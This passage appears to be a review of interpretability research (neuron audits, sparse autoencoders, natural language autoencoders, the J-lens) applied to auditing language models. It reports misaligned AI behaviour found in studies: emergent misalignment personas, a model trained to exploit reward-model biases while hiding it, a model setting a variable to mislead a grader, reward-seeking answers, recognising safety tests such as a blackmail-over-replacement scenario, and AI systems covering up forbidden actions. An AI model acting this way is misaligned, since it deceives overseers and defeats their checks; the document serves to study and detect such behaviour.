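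Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, so facts aren't easy to delete. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalls it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers used neurons to detect harmful text and steer the model. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each concept based on what activates them and what they output, without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Dictionaries also tend to detect concepts less well than probes when labels are available, but they have to be trained, while neurons are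 already part of the model and need no further training.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. To make this comparison with a dictionary, one would first have to check that it still fits the changed model. They also compared neurons in models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

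### Readable neurons and superposition

If Cammarata's estimate is right and most poles do have one main function, whether this counts against superposition depends on which part of the model one examines. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an older post on an AI safety forum, explains that a model with more features than neurons must have some neurons that correspond to more than one feature, though the converse does not hold. Neurons that each had exactly one meaning would therefore be strong evidence against superposition among neurons.

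The audits don't quite show that, because their results depend on how much weak activity they include. Many of the polysemantic neurons in the toy networks could seem to represent one main feature, because their other features appeared only at weaker activations. Ablating weak activity in Qwen does little damage, which suggests that any extra features in that activity matter less, but a rare feature would hardly affect the average loss even if it were essential to the model.

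Readable neurons may even strengthen the case for superposition in the residual stream. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or more than 100 neurons per dimension. If most of these neurons have a clear meaning that stays roughly the same across layers, the stream must represent far more meanings than it has dimensions, unless most neurons duplicate one another.

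### Phrases, colours and other things that dictionaries find

Shabalin and Piotrowski expected transcoders to beat neurons at detecting specific concepts, since a dictionary has room for many more concepts. But on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single latent in every model they tried. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron scored higher on 79 tasks and lower on 15. The tasks on which latents scored higher were consistently those of detecting a two-word phrase. They used the test data to choose the best layer for both neurons and latents, so all the scores are a little too high.

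Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Half of the examples contained the phrase, and the other half had one of its words without the other. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, leaving latents little room to score higher. But in the web text that activated each unit most strongly, the latents were responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neurons in almost none. A neuron can pass the test by responding more to "social security" than to "social media" or "airport security", even if it responds far more strongly to something else. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same problem with compound terms in early layers.

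Not every dictionary has this advantage. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched the phrase in 2.6% of cases and a Matryoshka one in 21.7%. Neurons matched it in 20.1% of cases in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons per layer than a dense model that uses similar compute. If neurons become more specific as models gain more of them, dictionaries may lose some of their advantage in matching phrases.

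It is also unclear whether the models treat these phrases as units. A transcoder can lower its loss by giving a common phrase its own latent, just as an SAE can give one to a blue square, even if the model does nothing similar. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they don't know how far the model represents what such latents pick out. Their slope measurements give some reason for doubt, since the latents that don't copy neurons contributed so little to matching the block's behaviour.

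The clearest case in favour of dictionaries comes from Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one late layer are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents for "red" alone, each of which combines two to four neurons. Among the times one of these neurons is active, those when the "red" latent is also active form a distinct group. The dictionary seems to have separated a meaning that is present in the neurons but that no single neuron isolates. The evidence covers one word in one model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it preliminary.

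Dictionaries may also still be worth using in early layers, because few latents there match a neuron, possibly because the neurons are more polysemantic. Attention blocks have no neurons in this sense, so the alternative to a dictionary there, as in the residual stream, is a probe or some other way of choosing directions. Even within MLP blocks, attribution graphs made from the best public transcoders trace more of the model's output back to the prompt than graphs with the same number of active neurons do.

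## What unsupervised methods found in audits of large models

Auditors who find a model misbehaving often can't name the concept that would explain the behavior, so they can't train a probe to detect that concept. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse dictionaries for such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried them on versions of their own commercial models, and Anthropic has since developed two other methods that also search without labels.

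### A persona behind bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

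Nothing in bad car advice mentions crime, so the training data alone didn't explain the change. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and computed how much each latent's average activity had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(M_D) - \bar f_i(M)$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $M_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The researchers averaged this number over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, about one in 2,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

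Several of the ten represent unpleasant characters. Adding the direction of the most powerful one, labelled "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the latent from 1,000 candidates for its effect on misalignment. The latent was also active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice, which is more convincing. Its activity distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the models' answers showed anything wrong.

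Simpler methods might also have found the persona. For some models, reading their written reasoning might have been enough. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and in its reasoning it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT". Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning, as Shone and Dunlap did with other models, might also have worked. So might subtracting the original model's average activation vector from the fine-tuned model's, though the resulting direction would mix the persona with everything else that training had changed. The SAE separated these changes and supplied text from which to interpret each one.

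*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the comparison but cancels out changes that come only from training on a particular subject. The researchers then chose features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, deception, harmful content or mockery. This is a reasonable way to study personas further, but it doesn't count as a second independent discovery, because they already knew what to look for.

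### Activations turned into text

Somebody using an SAE still has to work out what each latent means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

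$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The trained NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

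The reconstruction error does not measure readability, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the text.

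The descriptions still contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the passage, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects in this way.

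The verbalizer is a language model, so its output may also include inferences that go beyond what the activation vector contains. An SAE latent is a much simpler function of the vector and has less capacity to add such inferences.

The best evidence for NLAs comes from a fault that the team could trace to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later switched to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

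The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Reading the model's answers had revealed the problem but not its cause, and someone would have had to suspect that "the user is Russian" was involved before building a probe for it. But a search for training examples with an English prompt and a foreign-language answer would have found the same fault, and the symptom might have led the researchers to try that search without an NLA.

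In another case, the team asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result.

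The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had detected the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

Descriptions can also be tested by editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Haiku, and the NLA again found "rabbit" on the line break. They rewrote the description $z$ as $z'$, with "mouse" in place of "rabbit", "house" in place of "habit" and "cheese" in place of "carrot", and steered the model with

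$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z') - \text{AR}(z)$$

This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it shows that the description captured something that affects the rhyme.

### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and other researchers created a model with a known secret so that auditors could compete to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, so noticing the preference for chocolate isn't enough.

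Bricken and others later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text without the documents. They then gave different combinations of tools to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

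| What the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | no reliable improvement | the agent could find the root cause |
| Only the first-stage data, including the invented documents | no reliable improvement | no benefit, because searching already worked well |
| All the training data | no reliable improvement | more wins |

The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting reward models in general. With the NLA, a successful agent typically asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and then found a description of the model's activity that mentioned known biases of reward models.

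An SAE was therefore not necessary for this task, and was useful only if its training data included the secret. An ordinary text search was often the fastest method. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later training and mostly searched there.

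The comparison favours the NLA in two ways. First, the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE had to learn everything from general text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA training draws out this hidden knowledge. This helps an auditor but makes it harder to tell how much of the explanation came from the activation vector. Second, the researchers changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

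The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often named specific biases but didn't mention reward models. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases, which agents could look for by talking to the model. They mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already found to its cause.

### Words the model could say

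Dictionaries and NLAs are both designed to account for as much of an activation vector as possible. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, is designed to find something much narrower. Anthropic explains in its announcement that the search began with the observation that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. The researchers wanted to find activity in Claude that could influence what it might say later, even if Claude wasn't about to say it.

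Their study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came out in July 2026. To compute the J-lens, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

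Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into next-token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens whose directions best match an activation vector are the words that the vector tends to make the model say. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage.

A J-lens needs no labels, but it has a fixed vocabulary. The basic version has no separate direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

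No more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any one time. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions together with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so an SAE could reconstruct most of that variation without capturing the J-space well. The experiments suggest that the J-space nevertheless contributes disproportionately to the model's computation.

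Most of these experiments swap one word for another in the model's activations. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are at right angles and have length one, and an activation vector has strength 3 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The swap changes these strengths to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name was in the prompt.

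Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes "8". This weakens the possible objection that the swap works only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

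J-lens directions are selected for their effect on what the model says, so a change in its answer is partly to be expected. The researchers therefore also represented the concepts without using the J-lens, by averaging activations on suitable prompts. They split each resulting vector into the part inside the J-space and everything else, then swapped each part separately:

| Experiment | J-lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Everything else |
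|---|---|---|---|
| Changing which sport, country or other item the model says it thought of (new item among its top five outputs) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Changing the middle step of a two-step question (matching answer comes first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. Even the 28% mostly depended on the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the rest of the vector from changing the J-space in later layers.

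A model can also use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with 16 kinds of question, the basic swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap.

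Some tasks don't seem to use the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only on the tokens of a question about it. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Character counting gave a similar result. Sonnet could break lines at about the right width with no numbers visible in the J-lens, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the same change altered the answer. An empty readout therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information or isn't using it. Someone using only the J-lens during ordinary writing would have missed the counting curve that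 Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found with a dictionary.

Older methods could have found many of the individual words. The middle steps in two-step questions are easy to guess, and the researchers built probes for them. They also report that the logit lens, which skips $J_\ell$ and applies the model's output matrix directly to earlier layers, captures much of the same structure but is less reliable, especially in early layers. Neither probes nor the logit lens had shown that such a small part of the activations has so much influence on what the model can report and reason with.

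In audits, the J-lens produced the words "reward" and "bias" when applied to a model trained to exploit reward models' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" when applied to one trained to write malicious code. The first result agrees with what the NLA found using a different method. Both models had known faults, so the audits were a fair test of the lens but did not discover anything new about a model in public use.

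The original lens was also noisier than necessary. An October 2026 update from Anthropic describes the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens recovered the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

The study's title comes from global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the research, Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human workspace. The study takes no position on subjective experience, and Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels anything, as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out.

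### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Nanda lists Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the case studies that influenced his ideas about how to do interpretability. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it is harder to tell when it suspects one without saying so.

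Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it, after it learns that he is having an affair. In the example they give, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activity referred to the situation as constructed.

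To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each conversation and had the NLA describe the model's activity on each. They counted the conversation as test-aware if a grader found recognition of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. A rule like this magnifies small errors. If each description has an independent chance $q$ of a false alarm, the chance for the whole conversation is

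$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

so one false alarm in 1,000 descriptions would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. On 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two (4%), both of them about designing tests.

The researchers used this as a rough background level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. (With only 50 sessions, the true background rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% is weak evidence.)

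The researchers couldn't directly observe what the model believed, so they checked the NLA's rate by changing things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same, though several of the differences were within the noise. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but they don't show that a rate of 20% means the model is 20% sure.

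In one case, the blackmail test, the written reasoning openly mentioned a test in more conversations than the NLA flagged, apparently because the NLA covered only 50 of several thousand tokens and often missed the relevant passage.

A supervised method might have worked here too. The steering directions came from comparing the model's activity on prompts that said it was being tested with matched prompts that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe, or simply asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because the model might answer dishonestly, or realize only when asked that it had been tested.

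According to the J-space study, words such as "fake" and "fictional" also sometimes appear in the J-lens during safety tests. Removing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence that recognising a test matters, because it links the model's hidden activity to a change in its behaviour.

NLAs have also found unstated reasoning about how a model's work would be graded. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite an instruction not to, then set a variable in its code to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model saw the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Someone reading the code could have noticed that the variable was false, but would have had to guess why the model had set it.

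The team studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the difference to steer the model at a single token, it gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

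NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model writes. They generate about 500 tokens of description for each activation vector and become impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. SAEs and probes take much less compute and might be able to monitor all of a model's activity.

### A change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing main goal of fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is studying how to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and how to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise,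 at several levels of detail.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model during such incidents.

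Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* attributes the field's wider change of direction to disappointment with dictionaries in 2024 and 2025. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work now needs. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that researchers have stopped using dictionaries. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the team used an attribution graph to check what the NLA had suggested.
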